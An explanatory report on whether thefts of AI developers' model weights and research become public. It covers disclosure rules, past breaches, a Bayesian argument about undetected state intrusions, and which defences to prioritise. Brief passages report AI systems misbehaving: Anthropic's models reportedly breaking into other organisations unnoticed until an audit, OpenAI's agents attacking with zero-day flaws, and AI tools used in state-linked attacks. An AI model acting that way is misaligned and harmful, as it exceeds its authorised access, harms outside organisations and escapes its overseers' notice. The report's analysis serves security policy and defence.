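| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" involving one of the most capable models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Not automatically |

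### Testing the rules on a stolen model

Suppose a spy copies the weights of a private American developer's best model. The spy accesses no customer records, and nobody has yet used the stolen copy to hurt anyone. The company discovers the theft a month later.

Every US state has a breach law, and all of them concern personal data. California's covers a name combined with something like a Social Security number or medical information, and an email address combined with its password. Model weights are not personal data, so these laws would not require a company to disclose their theft. California's definition would also leave out some customer data, such as the names, email addresses and approximate locations that an attacker took from Mixpanel, OpenAI's analytics supplier.

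The GDPR defines personal data much more broadly, as any information about an identifiable person, but on a plain reading the spy has still taken none. However, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. If someone could extract people's details from the stolen weights, a regulator might treat the theft as a personal data breach. Even then, the regulator would not have to publish the company's report. A real spy would probably also use an employee's account and see colleagues' names, but the company would have to report this only if it put those colleagues at some risk.

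The rule most likely to make such a theft public is Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which listed companies use to report important events as they happen. The SEC (2023), which regulates US securities markets, adopted the rule because companies were disclosing too few incidents and describing them inconsistently. It covers material incidents, meaning those that a sensible investor would very probably consider when deciding whether to buy or sell the shares. Harm to a company's competitiveness may count, so a theft of model weights could qualify even if every system kept running.

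The rule does not apply to the spy's victim or to OpenAI, however, because both are private. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a share offering in June, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026), but had not listed by mid-November. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, called a listing "something OpenAI will obviously consider in the future" in an interview for The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO signals AI market maturity, but investment bubble poses risks* (2026).

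Anthropic was also private until 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq. Its IPO raised $81.3 billion, the most of any company to that point, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June, and Google's parent, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have been public for years. OpenAI is therefore the only leading American frontier developer that the rule does not cover.

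If the spy had stolen from Anthropic after its listing, the company would have had to decide without unreasonable delay whether the theft was material and, if it was, file within four business days of deciding. The public might still learn little, because the SEC dropped a proposed requirement to say whether an intruder had stolen data. A filing has to mention stolen weights only if the company considers that detail material. The US Attorney General can also delay a filing that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, for up to 30 days and then up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final 60 days for national security, and the SEC can grant more time after that. A theft by a foreign intelligence service would be the obvious case for using all of these delays.

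The size of the company matters too. Anthropic's business depends on its models, so it would struggle to call the loss of its best one immaterial. The same theft might matter less to investors in Google's parent, which earns most of its money from advertising. The rule had applied to large companies for less than two weeks when Google found Linwei Ding's uploads around 29 December 2023, but the public learned of the theft from an indictment in March 2024.

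The SEC refused to exempt incidents on a supplier's systems, so the rule still applies when a company keeps its data with someone else. But the company generally doesn't have to ask the supplier for information outside their usual channels of communication.

The SEC may repeal or change Item 1.05. In May 2025 a group of banking associations petitioned the SEC to rescind it, arguing partly that public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting, according to LexBlog (2025). Five trade associations repeated the request in April 2026 and asked for a much narrower rule if the SEC would not drop it, according to Free Writings & Perspectives (2026). The SEC appears not to have proposed a repeal. But its chair, Paul Atkins, wants materiality to be the only standard for disclosure, and the SEC expects to finish some of its reforms in early 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public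 Company Agenda* (2026). Item 1.05 already depends on materiality, so it could remain under that standard.

Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but its reporting duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed a September 2026 publication target and sent the rule to the White House budget office for review on 1 October (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). It was still under review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

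Until CISA's proposed reporting rule takes effect, an AI developer whose files a spy steals has no duty to tell the agency. Afterwards it probably would. The rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, including information technology, and would require them to report a substantial loss of confidentiality. Copying a developer's most valuable files should meet that test, though the final wording could change that. The report would stay confidential. CISA may share its contents with other federal agencies, but may publish them only in anonymised form.

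California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to covering this case. It counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or copying them out of the company, as a critical safety incident, but only if death or bodily injury results. The spy has hurt nobody, so the developer doesn't have to report the theft. If someone later used the stolen model in a deadly attack, the theft could become reportable, but only once the developer learned that the attackers had used its model.

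The other kinds of critical safety incident are harm from a catastrophic risk, injury caused by loss of control of a model, and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. A California Legislature analysis of the bill put the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but Californians have no right to know when those protections fail.

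Even when an incident must be reported, few people would see the report. Under the law's text, as reproduced by CounselStack, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The emergency office must send the legislature its first yearly summary on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

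New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline but may have the same gap. The version that legislators passed in 2025 listed theft of a frontier model's weights as a safety incident if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Legislators then amended the Act along the lines of SB 53. The amended Act probably includes SB 53's injury condition, in which case the developer would not have to report the theft in New York either.

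The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a theft with no such result doesn't clearly qualify. But the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act, covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, including those in which its weights are copied out. A developer that has signed the Code must send the AI Office a first report within five days of becoming aware of such a breach, compared with two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death.

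OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this deadline. The Act's duties concern models on the EU market, so it is less clear that they would cover the theft of a model the developer had never released. For a released model, the Code is the only one of these measures that would clearly require the private developer to tell anyone about a theft in December 2026. The AI Office would not have to tell the public.

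### The forum at OpenAI

OpenAI faced a smaller version of this choice after a hacker read its staff forum in early 2023. Jackson reported that executives told the whole company at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the FBI or the public, which learned of the break-in from the press about fifteen months later.

The executives kept the break-in from the public because it had not affected customers' or partners' data. They didn't tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual and therefore no threat to national security.

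The first reason closely follows the law. OpenAI was private, and no rule then in force required a private company to report the loss of research discussions. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act had not yet been enacted. Disclosure also depends heavily on whose information a company loses. A few weeks before the meeting, a software fault had shown some ChatGPT subscribers' billing details to other users, and OpenAI published a detailed technical explanation of it.

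The second reason is weaker, since only OpenAI had judged who the hacker was. Some employees also objected at the time and questioned whether the company was doing enough to keep its technology from foreign adversaries. Leopold Aschenbrenner was one of these critics, and OpenAI disputed his account of its security.

GZERO Media pointed out that the public had its own interest in the breach. The United States limits exports of advanced chips to keep China from catching up in AI, and if Beijing can take what it needs from poorly protected companies, Washington would have to change its approach. Officials can't take such losses into account if companies don't report them. OpenAI could have met most of this objection with a private call to the FBI, with little downside and without publishing the hacker's method or the contents of the forum.

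Most of the newer laws would not have changed the outcome. The hacker reportedly never reached the systems that hold the models, so neither SB 53 nor its New York counterpart would apply. The EU's Code might apply, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model", not only stolen weights. But OpenAI could argue that staff discussions are not closely enough related to any particular model. CIRCIA could cover the breach once its rule takes effect, if CISA considers the loss substantial.

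### Who wants a breach to be known

Security researchers build their reputations by publishing what they find, and firms such as Wiz also sell products that find the same problems. In the summer of 2024, a data engineer, Pedro José Pereira Vieito, revealed that ChatGPT's Mac app stored conversations as plain text. OpenAI encrypted them after the news site The Verge raised the problem, according to Jackson. The public therefore heard about this flaw within days of its discovery, though nobody was known to have exploited it. At about the same time, the public first heard about a break-in that had happened the year before.

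Extortionists publicize breaches because a threat to release files only works if the victim believes it. Prosecutors publicize them too, since they can't try a thief such as Ding without describing the theft.

Most victims would rather keep a breach quiet, because disclosure can drive away customers and show rivals where the company is weak. In 2023 the SEC listed litigation, regulatory investigations and damage to reputation among the possible effects of an incident. It also cited evidence that companies may be underreporting incidents, and warned that employees who know about a breach before investors do can trade on it.

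Reporting rules can favor companies that fail to detect breaches. Deadlines start when a company discovers an incident or decides that it is serious, so a company with poor logs has fewer incidents to report. If a thief had used the misconfigured storage link from Microsoft's researchers without Microsoft finding out, the company could not have reported the theft. Item 1.05 requires companies to judge without unreasonable delay how serious an incident is, but only once they have discovered it.

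Intelligence agencies have their own reasons for not wanting a theft made public. An agency may have learned of it by reading the thief's messages or watching the server where the files arrive, and an announcement might lead the thief to realise this and change methods. One trade association told the SEC that disclosure "may alert malicious actors that we have uncovered their illegal activities" when defence and intelligence agencies want that kept secret. An agency might also tell a company about a theft only if the company agrees not to disclose it.

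The spy, the company and the government that catches the spy can therefore all benefit from keeping a theft secret. A journalist is then likely to learn of it only if an insider objects, as people at OpenAI did.

### The case for confidentiality

Companies that opposed Item 1.05 had serious arguments. They told the SEC that an early announcement could warn an intruder who was still inside the network, and that others might copy the attack. The risk of copying is greatest when the weakness is in a supplier that many companies share. For example, an announcement during the attack on the LiteLLM library could have shown other thieves which package to examine. Some also feared that companies would share fewer warnings with one another if lawyers could later use those warnings to question what a company had told investors.

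These objections apply more to technical details than to the fact that a break-in happened, and the SEC accepted that distinction. A company must disclose a material incident even while it is going on, but it does not have to reveal details of its systems or its response that would help an attacker. The SEC acknowledged that disclosure might tip off an intruder, but thought investors' need for timely information justified the risk.

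A company whose model weights are stolen has a further reason to keep quiet. A public announcement would tell criminals that a copy exists outside the developer's control, and would help anyone offered the copy judge whether it is genuine. Neither concern is a good reason to hide the theft from the government, which might be able to trace the copy or warn other developers about the method.

Confidential reporting is useful for that purpose. A company may describe its mistakes to CISA more frankly if it knows that the press and its rivals won't see the description. CISA could then warn other companies without naming the victim. But outsiders couldn't check whether CISA had acted on the reports, and they would learn little from anonymised totals about who is attacking AI companies, since ten intrusions in a year could be the work of ten amateurs or of one intelligence service.

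Some commenters suggested that the SEC let companies file a confidential report during a police investigation and unseal it afterwards. The SEC instead let the Attorney General delay disclosure. The commenters' idea is attractive for private AI developers, which currently file nothing with the SEC, because it would protect an investigation while it lasts and still give the public an account of the theft. The breach of OpenAI's forum would have been a good candidate, because by July 2024 OpenAI had fixed the underlying problem and the hacker already knew what had happened.

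### What tends to become public

Breaches that affect customers are among the most likely to become public. In seven of the 25 incidents counted earlier, the most sensitive thing lost was customers' data, prompts or keys. Legal requirements don't account for all seven disclosures. OpenAI published its notice about Mixpanel even though the data fell outside definitions of personal information like California's. A company that has to warn thousands of customers can't expect the news to stay private anyway.

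Open databases and keys in public code are also overrepresented, because researchers can find them from outside and have reasons to publish. Thefts by criminals who want attention or a ransom are overrepresented too, while criminals who quietly resell stolen access are easier to miss. Insiders appear mainly when an employer calls the police or when the insider is careless.

Companies listed on a stock exchange are also more likely to disclose breaches. The only state intrusion among the 25 was at Microsoft, a listed company, which reported it under Item 1.05 in January 2024, a month after the rule began to apply to large companies. Microsoft said in the filing that the break-in had not had a material impact on its operations, so it probably disclosed more than it had to. A private developer in the same position could have kept the break-in secret.

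The public record is least complete for quiet thefts of research, code or weights from private developers. The thief has no reason to boast, customers have lost nothing, and researchers scanning from outside have nothing to find. By late 2027, CISA and the EU's AI Office may have longer lists of such thefts than anyone outside government.

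## Does the lack of confirmed state breaches mean that the state threat is low?

The public record contains no confirmed case of a state's hackers reaching a frontier developer's AI work. Someone who takes this as good news has to reason roughly as follows:

1. States would have tried to break into frontier AI developers.
2. If a state had succeeded, somebody would have discovered it.
3. Whoever discovered it would have made it public and named the state.
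4. Nobody has done so.
5. Therefore no state has succeeded, and the threat from states is low.

The lack of confirmed state breaches of AI developers is good evidence that none occurred only if a successful theft would probably have come to light. If nobody has reported a plane crash near a city, there probably wasn't one, because thousands of people would have seen it. But a stranger could read the letters in an unlocked drawer without anyone noticing, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that the letters are still private. Even if no state has breached an AI developer so far, the threat could still be high.

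### Have states tried, and could they have succeeded?

States have almost certainly tried to breach AI companies. A suspected Chinese group sent malware to OpenAI's staff in 2024. In June 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that China-affiliated hackers had been the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the previous year, according to The Straits Times. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) notes that researchers link one Chinese group, Storm-0558, to a campaign as far back as 2009 against more than two dozen companies, including Google.

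The argument relies on the unstated assumption that some attempts would have worked. Anthropic supported that assumption when its August 2026 Risk Report acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the required level. Anthropic's admission about its own security is better evidence than the leaked security ratings in the Financial Times, which Reuters could not independently verify, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

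If states have made only half-hearted attempts so far, the silence is no evidence that developers could withstand a serious one.

### How much silence should change an estimate

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising an estimate given new evidence. Applying it here means comparing how likely the lack of confirmed state breaches would be if a state had broken in with how likely it would be if none had.

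Suppose that, before looking at the public record, we think there is a 50% chance that a state has broken into some frontier developer. Then out of 200 equally likely possible worlds, 100 have had a breach and 100 have not. If 85% of such breaches stay unpublished, 85 of the 100 worlds with a breach have no public report of it and 15 do. None of the 100 worlds without a breach has a public report of one, assuming that nobody confirms a breach that never happened.

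No state breach has been confirmed, so we can rule out the 15 worlds in which one was. That leaves 185 worlds, and 85 of them (about 46%) contain a breach. The lack of a confirmed breach therefore lowers the estimate by only four percentage points, from 50%.

If only 20% of breaches stay unpublished, we can rule out 80 of the worlds with a breach. That leaves 120 worlds, 20 of them with a breach, so the estimate falls to about 17%.

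In general, if p is the prior probability of a breach and h is the chance that a breach stays hidden from the public, the updated probability is p × h ÷ (p × h + 1 − p). Nobody has measured p or h, so these inputs are illustrative. The table gives results for other values.

| Estimate before considering the silence | If 85% of breaches stay unpublished | If 50% do | If 20% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
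| 50% | 46% | 33% | 17% |
| 80% | 77% | 67% | 44% |

The lack of confirmed state breaches lowers the estimated probability of a breach in every cell of the table, so it is evidence against one. But the prior matters as much. Someone who starts at 80% and thinks few breaches stay hidden ends up at 44%, close to someone who starts at 50% and thinks most stay hidden.

The lack of confirmed state breaches is stronger evidence against frequent thefts than against a single one. If states had broken in five times, and each breach had an 85% chance of staying unpublished, the chance that all five stayed unpublished would be about 44%. Someone who had thought five breaches and none equally likely should then lower their estimate for five from 50% to 31%. This assumes that the breaches are independent, which is doubtful, because one discovery can expose a group's other break-ins and the same motives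 for secrecy would apply to all of them.

The public learns that a state was behind a breach only if somebody discovers the breach and publicly names the state. If each step happened nine times in ten, about 20% of state breaches would never be publicly attributed to a state. If somebody discovered half of the breaches and publicly named the state in three in ten of those, the figure would be 85%. Break-ins at other organisations give some idea of which rates are more realistic.

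### How long state intrusions stay hidden elsewhere

Hackers broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes network management software, and hid malicious code in its product updates. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, cites the company's chief executive as saying that they got in as early as January 2019. Investigators had first dated the breach to September 2019, and by May 2021 SolarWinds still did not know exactly when or how the hackers first got in, according to TechTarget.

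Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds sent corrupted updates to the product's 18,000 customers, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*. The company later estimated that the hackers went on to affect fewer than 100 of them. The hackers removed their code from SolarWinds' systems in June 2020, according to iTnews' *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack*. Six months later, on 12 December, the security firm FireEye told SolarWinds about the breach, which had begun almost two years earlier.

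In 2023 Storm-0558 read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to Beijing. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge login tokens that Microsoft's email service accepted. It entered mailboxes in May, and the State Department noticed on 15 June. By then the hackers could have read any mailbox on the service, and they downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

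The department caught them because it had written its own alert rule for a log of mailbox access, which was available only to customers who paid for a more expensive licence. Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion.

The loss of the key was much harder to trace. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, but in March 2024 it still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. According to Duo's *CSRB*, the operation may have begun as early as 2021, when the group compromised a device. This seems to be an employee's laptop that the Cyber Safety Review Board criticised Microsoft for letting onto its network that year, after Microsoft bought the employee's company.

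The stolen key is the closest parallel here to stolen model weights, because Microsoft lost its most valuable secret without noticing. A customer noticed the hackers when they used the key on Microsoft's own service. Someone who copies a model's weights can run them on their own computers without returning to the developer's systems, so customers would not have the same chance to notice.

The 25 incidents counted earlier do not include this theft, because the hackers were after the email of Microsoft's customers. But Microsoft trains its own models, so a broader rule would include the case and raise the number of incidents attributed to states from one to two.

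Some state hackers have kept access to networks for years. Volt Typhoon, a group linked to China's military, began entering American ports, utilities and other infrastructure in 2019 or earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation retold by the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg. The hackers returned to one regional airport's network every six months to check that they still had access, and they spent at least nine months in a water treatment system's network.

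In the autumn of 2023 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, warned telecom and technology executives about these intrusions at a secret White House meeting. Nobody in the room knew that another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, was already deep inside American phone networks. Even officials who were looking for Chinese hackers, with classified intelligence, had missed a second campaign against companies they were briefing.

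The breaches of US agencies in November 2026 became public much faster. Hackers attacked the FBI's National Crime Information Center, which police use to check warrants and criminal records, on 19 November, according to unnamed sources cited in Greig's *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (2026). CNN reported the attack the next day. But on 21 November it was unclear when or how the intruders had got in, according to Stevenson's *Cyberattacks disrupt US Government systems as FBI probes suspected breach* (2026). The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also discovered a breach of an unclassified network for analysing publicly available information, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA and US Spy Chiefs Hit by Data Breach*.

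| Intrusion | Earliest known entry | Discovery | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | January 2019 | December 2020 | FireEye, a security company |
| US officials' email at Microsoft | May 2023 (Microsoft's own network possibly 2021) | 15 June 2023 | State Department, a customer |
| Volt Typhoon | 2019 or earlier | By autumn 2023 | Government and private investigators |
| FBI crime database | Reportedly 19 November 2026 | By 20 November 2026 | Not public |
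| CIA open-source network | Not public | By late November 2026 | The agencies |

Sambad English's *China-linked hackers suspected of breaching CIA, FBI systems using AI tool* cites a 4 December New York Times report that officials were "more confident" that China-affiliated hackers had carried out the FBI and CIA intrusions and another at the Agriculture Department. The hackers reportedly used Artex, an open-source AI tool that automates attacks. In some cases intruders using Artex gained privileged access in under three hours, according to an FBI alert described in Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*.

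These breaches came to light within days, but that doesn't show that other state hacking would. The intruders were moving fast across many targets, and the Times said it was unclear whether the activity went beyond opportunistic probing. An intelligence service that wanted a developer's weights would have more reason to go slowly to avoid detection.

Famous breaches are a poor guide to how long hackers usually stay hidden, since some became famous because the hackers hid for so long. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) avoids this problem by pooling the break-ins that the Google-owned security company investigated in 2025. The median dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and discovery, was 14 days across all cases but 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers. If AI developers are typical, a spy who entered one's network would have about an even chance of still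 being undiscovered after four months.

Hackers who used BRICKSTORM, a hidden entry point installed on network equipment, went undetected for an average of 393 days. Such equipment usually can't run the security software that watches laptops and servers. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they discover a spy, they may have no record of how the spy got in or what the spy copied first.

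Mandiant's figures still understate how well spies hide, because they leave out every intrusion that nobody discovered. Ransomware lowers the overall median time to detection, because in 44% of ransomware cases the victim learned of the break-in from the attackers. Outside organisations alerted the victim in 34% of all cases.

AI developers seem to miss breaches too. Hacktron's researchers told OpenAI about their own break-in, and Anthropic learned only through an audit that its models had been breaking into other organisations since April. The assumption that someone discovers nine in ten state intrusions within a year is therefore hard to defend.

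### Would anyone have announced it?

After a breach is discovered, it can take a long time for someone to work out that a state was responsible and say so publicly. On 13 December 2020, FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) announced the SolarWinds campaign but identified the hackers only by a tracking number. The US government formally blamed Russia in April 2021, and FireEye's researchers identified the hackers as a known group, APT29, in May 2022. APT29 is also called Midnight Blizzard, the group that read Microsoft employees' email.

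Investigators had many victims to compare in that case. With a single victim and incomplete logs, they may never identify the intruder. The attacker is unknown in six of the 25 incidents, so the record could already include an unrecognised state breach.

Governments also publish less than they know. By the evening of 4 December, none of the agencies involved had publicly confirmed who was behind the November breaches. On 30 November CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving tools such as Artex, but named no victims and blamed no country. The FBI's earlier alert listed technology among the sectors under attack. There is no evidence that an AI developer was among the victims, but the alerts would not show it if one had been.

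Even a published account can be wrong. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how Storm-0558 had probably obtained the key. Microsoft admitted to the Cyber Safety Review Board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about Microsoft's plans to do so.

Secrets known to many people tend to leak. A developer that lost its weights would have to involve security staff, executives, lawyers, outside investigators and probably government officials, any of whom might talk to a journalist. That is how the public learned of the forum break-in at OpenAI, but it took about fifteen months. At the same pace, a breach that OpenAI discovered in September 2025 would be reaching the press only now.

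Suppose that 60% of state breaches are discovered, and that 40% of those become public with the state named. Then 24% of state breaches are publicly attributed and 76% are not, so the lack of a confirmed case lowers a 50% prior that a breach occurred to about 43%. These figures are guesses too, but they fit the cases above better than 90% at each step does. If a state breached a private developer in the past year, the chance that the breach has not been publicly attributed is probably nearer 85% than 20%.

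### Why a sceptic might still trust the silence

AI companies and security agencies have reasons to publicise foreign theft, because it strengthens the case for chip export limits, government help with security and larger agency budgets. In November 2025 Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group "with high confidence" for using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Anthropic and three US agencies have also accused Chinese companies of distillation. A proven theft of weights would support these policies far better, so its absence from these announcements is some evidence that nobody has proof of one.

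But these announcements all concern outsiders' use of products open to customers. Reporting such misuse makes a developer look vigilant, but reporting the theft of its own weights would make it look careless. Microsoft did disclose two break-ins by state hackers, but in the first the hackers had read its customers' email, and it disclosed the second in a filing under a securities rule. Neither pressure would apply to a quiet theft of research from a privately held developer.

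A government's interest in blaming China also varies with its diplomacy. Shortly before a summit with Xi Jinping in November 2026, President Trump played down Chinese espionage in a Fox News interview. "We spy on China; they spy on us," he said.

A state can also get some of what it wants from AI companies without breaking in. It can use ordinary accounts to distil part of a model's ability, hire engineers who know a developer's methods, read published papers and download open models. Breaking in is risky and expensive by comparison, which is a good reason to lower our initial estimate of how likely states are to try it. This reasoning is weaker for things that only a break-in or a well-placed insider can supply, such as model weights or results that the developer has decided not to release. A large intelligence service can also combine methods, and what it learns from a new hire may help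 it find the right server.

The sceptic also argues that frontier developers have been famous since late 2022, and that each year without a confirmed state breach should lower the estimate further. Suppose that every hidden breach has a 30% chance of becoming public each year. A breach from early 2023 would then have only about a 24% chance of still being unpublished after nearly four years. If the sceptic had initially put the probability of such a breach at 50%, it would now fall to 19%. The same calculation gives 47% for a breach four months ago. On these figures, the sceptic can be fairly confident that no state breach happened in early 2023, but has learned almost nothing about the autumn of 2026.

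Assuming a steady 30% discovery rate probably makes the sceptic's case look stronger than it is. Logs expire, staff leave and companies replace their servers, so a theft that nobody noticed in its first year may become harder to discover later. Old breaches sometimes come to light through defectors, court cases or captured files, but nobody knows how often.

### When the target becomes more valuable

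Even if no state had ever breached an AI company, that record would be a poor guide to the future, because states' reasons for trying are getting stronger. On 2 December 2026 the NSA said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. The Free Press Journal cites US officials as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic have both developed software capable of breaking certain encryption standards. A rival that stole the discoveries could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*.

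A joint statement from the NSA and other US officials said that the risk was not immediate or widespread. Even so, foreign intelligence services now have a reason to break into these two companies that they did not have in 2023. They could not get the discoveries through distillation if the developers keep the discoveries out of their public models. The NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later, so a method for breaking the encryption would be useful to them immediately.

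A count of past incidents doesn't reflect this change because it gives a quiet year in 2023 the same weight as one in 2026. A shopkeeper who sold newspapers for ten years without a burglary would be unwise to rely on that record after starting to sell gold. Of the 25 incidents, 12 took place entirely in 2026, which also suggests that the past is a poor guide, although closer attention from journalists and researchers may explain part of the rise.

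Breaches have also become easier to attempt. CrowdStrike said in October that a China-connected group had used Artex against more than 200 organisations worldwide, including American semiconductor companies, according to Sambad English. Dakota Cary of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the Times that China's security services are often among the first hackers to use better new tools.

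Defences are improving as well. OpenAI moved engineers to defence work after the July break-ins, and Anthropic says it has invested heavily in protecting its weights. If developers improve faster than attackers, the state threat could fall even as the target becomes more valuable. But the lack of confirmed state breaches doesn't show who is ahead, because it could mean either that developers are keeping spies out or that they are failing to notice them.

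## Should AI companies fix basic security first or build defences against states?

AI developers have a limited number of security engineers. Some commentators want them to finish routine work first, such as stronger logins, timely software updates and regular log reviews. Others want them to start now on defences against foreign intelligence services, which take years to build.

### The case for each

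Most of the thieves in the record used stolen logins, leaked keys and badly configured systems, and companies already know how to close those routes. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, warns that attention to the most advanced models may leave basic security measures undone. It mentions authentication, resistance to phishing and checks on software suppliers only briefly, because it is mainly about who may use those models. Wiz, which found DeepSeek's exposed database, has made a similar complaint.

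Routine measures also make a state's work harder. Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that Midnight Blizzard, the Russian state group, had read its staff's email after trying common passwords on many accounts until one worked on an old test account without multi-factor login. This was the only confirmed state intrusion among the 25 incidents, and it began with a technique that a hobbyist could have used. A log alert also led the State Department to discover in 2023 that Storm-0558 was reading its email.

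A state that can guess a password doesn't need to use a zero-day, which loses its value once somebody notices and fixes the flaw. Fixing basic security weaknesses forces the state to use more expensive methods. That might stop a minor intelligence service, but not one with a budget of $1 billion, the largest RAND considers.

The argument for starting now is mostly about time. AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses AI companies' safety practices, argues that a company can't wait until it needs SL5, RAND's highest security level, because building it in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. It wants companies to work towards "SL5 optionality", the ability to turn on full defences quickly once their models are valuable enough.

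It argues that companies will need defences against states by the time AI makes their staff work about ten times as fast. If a rival could steal a model that capable immediately, the developer couldn't spend much time on safety without falling behind.

The estimate of a couple of years is weak evidence, because AI Lab Watch says it is only passing on impressions from conversations with security specialists. It may also be optimistic, since RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. AI Lab Watch conceded that companies didn't yet need such strong security when it wrote, but the NSA's warning in December 2026 that AI companies' discoveries threaten encryption weakens that point.

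Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early version of this argument in his memo to OpenAI's board after the forum break-in. In June 2024, after OpenAI had dismissed him, he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the future of AI, which argued that protecting secrets and weights from states would take an immense effort and that the leading developers were not on track. Anthropic later admitted that no leading developer could keep out the most capable state hackers, which supports him on that point.

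### What would have stopped five of the incidents

The table matches five recorded incidents to a routine measure that might have stopped each one.

| Incident | Routine measure | Would it have worked? | Would it slow a state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsus$ at Nvidia, 2022 | Physical login keys instead of passwords and text-message codes | Probably, if the group used its usual methods | Yes, until the state finds a software flaw or an insider |
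| Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–23 | Blocking uploads to personal cloud accounts, and checking the logs | It would have stopped his method or exposed him sooner | A little, because a trained spy would copy less and hide it better |
| Mercor, 2026 | Waiting before installing new software versions | Probably | Not if the state's code stays hidden for months |
| Contractors at Anthropic, 2026 | Keys that open only one model for one task | Probably | Yes, even if the state has a spy at a supplier |
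| Hacktron at OpenAI, 2026 | Updating the forum's software, and separating its logins from ChatGPT's | Yes, either would have broken the chain | Yes, although a state might know a newer flaw |

Waiting two weeks before installing new software versions can stop criminals but fail against a state. The delay would probably have protected Mercor, because the maintainers of the LiteLLM library removed the poisoned code within hours of its discovery. The corrupted SolarWinds updates went unnoticed for months, so customers who waited two weeks would still have installed them. Limiting which outside addresses a server could contact would have helped more, because the hidden code had to reach its operators.

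Narrow keys look like the best value of the five. If the key that Anthropic's contractors obtained had opened only the model they were meant to rate, it would have been little use for reaching Mythos Preview. The same limit would hinder a spy who took a job at the supplier, and the developer can impose it without the supplier's help.

These matches were made in hindsight, which makes prevention look easier than it was. Nvidia and OpenAI needed different measures, and neither could have known in advance which one it would need. A team at OpenAI that installed only security updates would have missed the fix for the forum's flaw, because the maintainers hadn't labelled it as a security update. A company has to apply all the routine measures nearly everywhere to benefit from them.

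Most recorded breaches were probably preventable, but it doesn't follow that most of all breaches were, because the ones that become public tend to be the kinds that routine measures prevent.

### What routine measures leave open

Multi-factor login doesn't stop a recruited insider, who already has a valid login and a legitimate reason to use it. Log review catches the theft only if it looks different from the insider's normal work. A developer can require two people to approve any access to the weights, so that a foreign intelligence service would have to recruit both. That doesn't protect research ideas, which an engineer can memorise.

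Physical access is a separate problem because many developers rent computing power in buildings that other companies run. A technician who can open a server might attach a device to it or remove a drive. Encrypting stored weights protects them if a drive is stolen, but the machine still has to decrypt them to run the model. The developer therefore also needs guards, locked cabinets and hardware that keeps the weights unreadable while in use.

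No updates exist for zero-day flaws, and states are no longer the only attackers that use them, as the attack by OpenAI's agents showed. The defence is to assume that any one program will fail and to limit what an intruder gains when it does, for example by keeping model weights on a network with no route to the internet.

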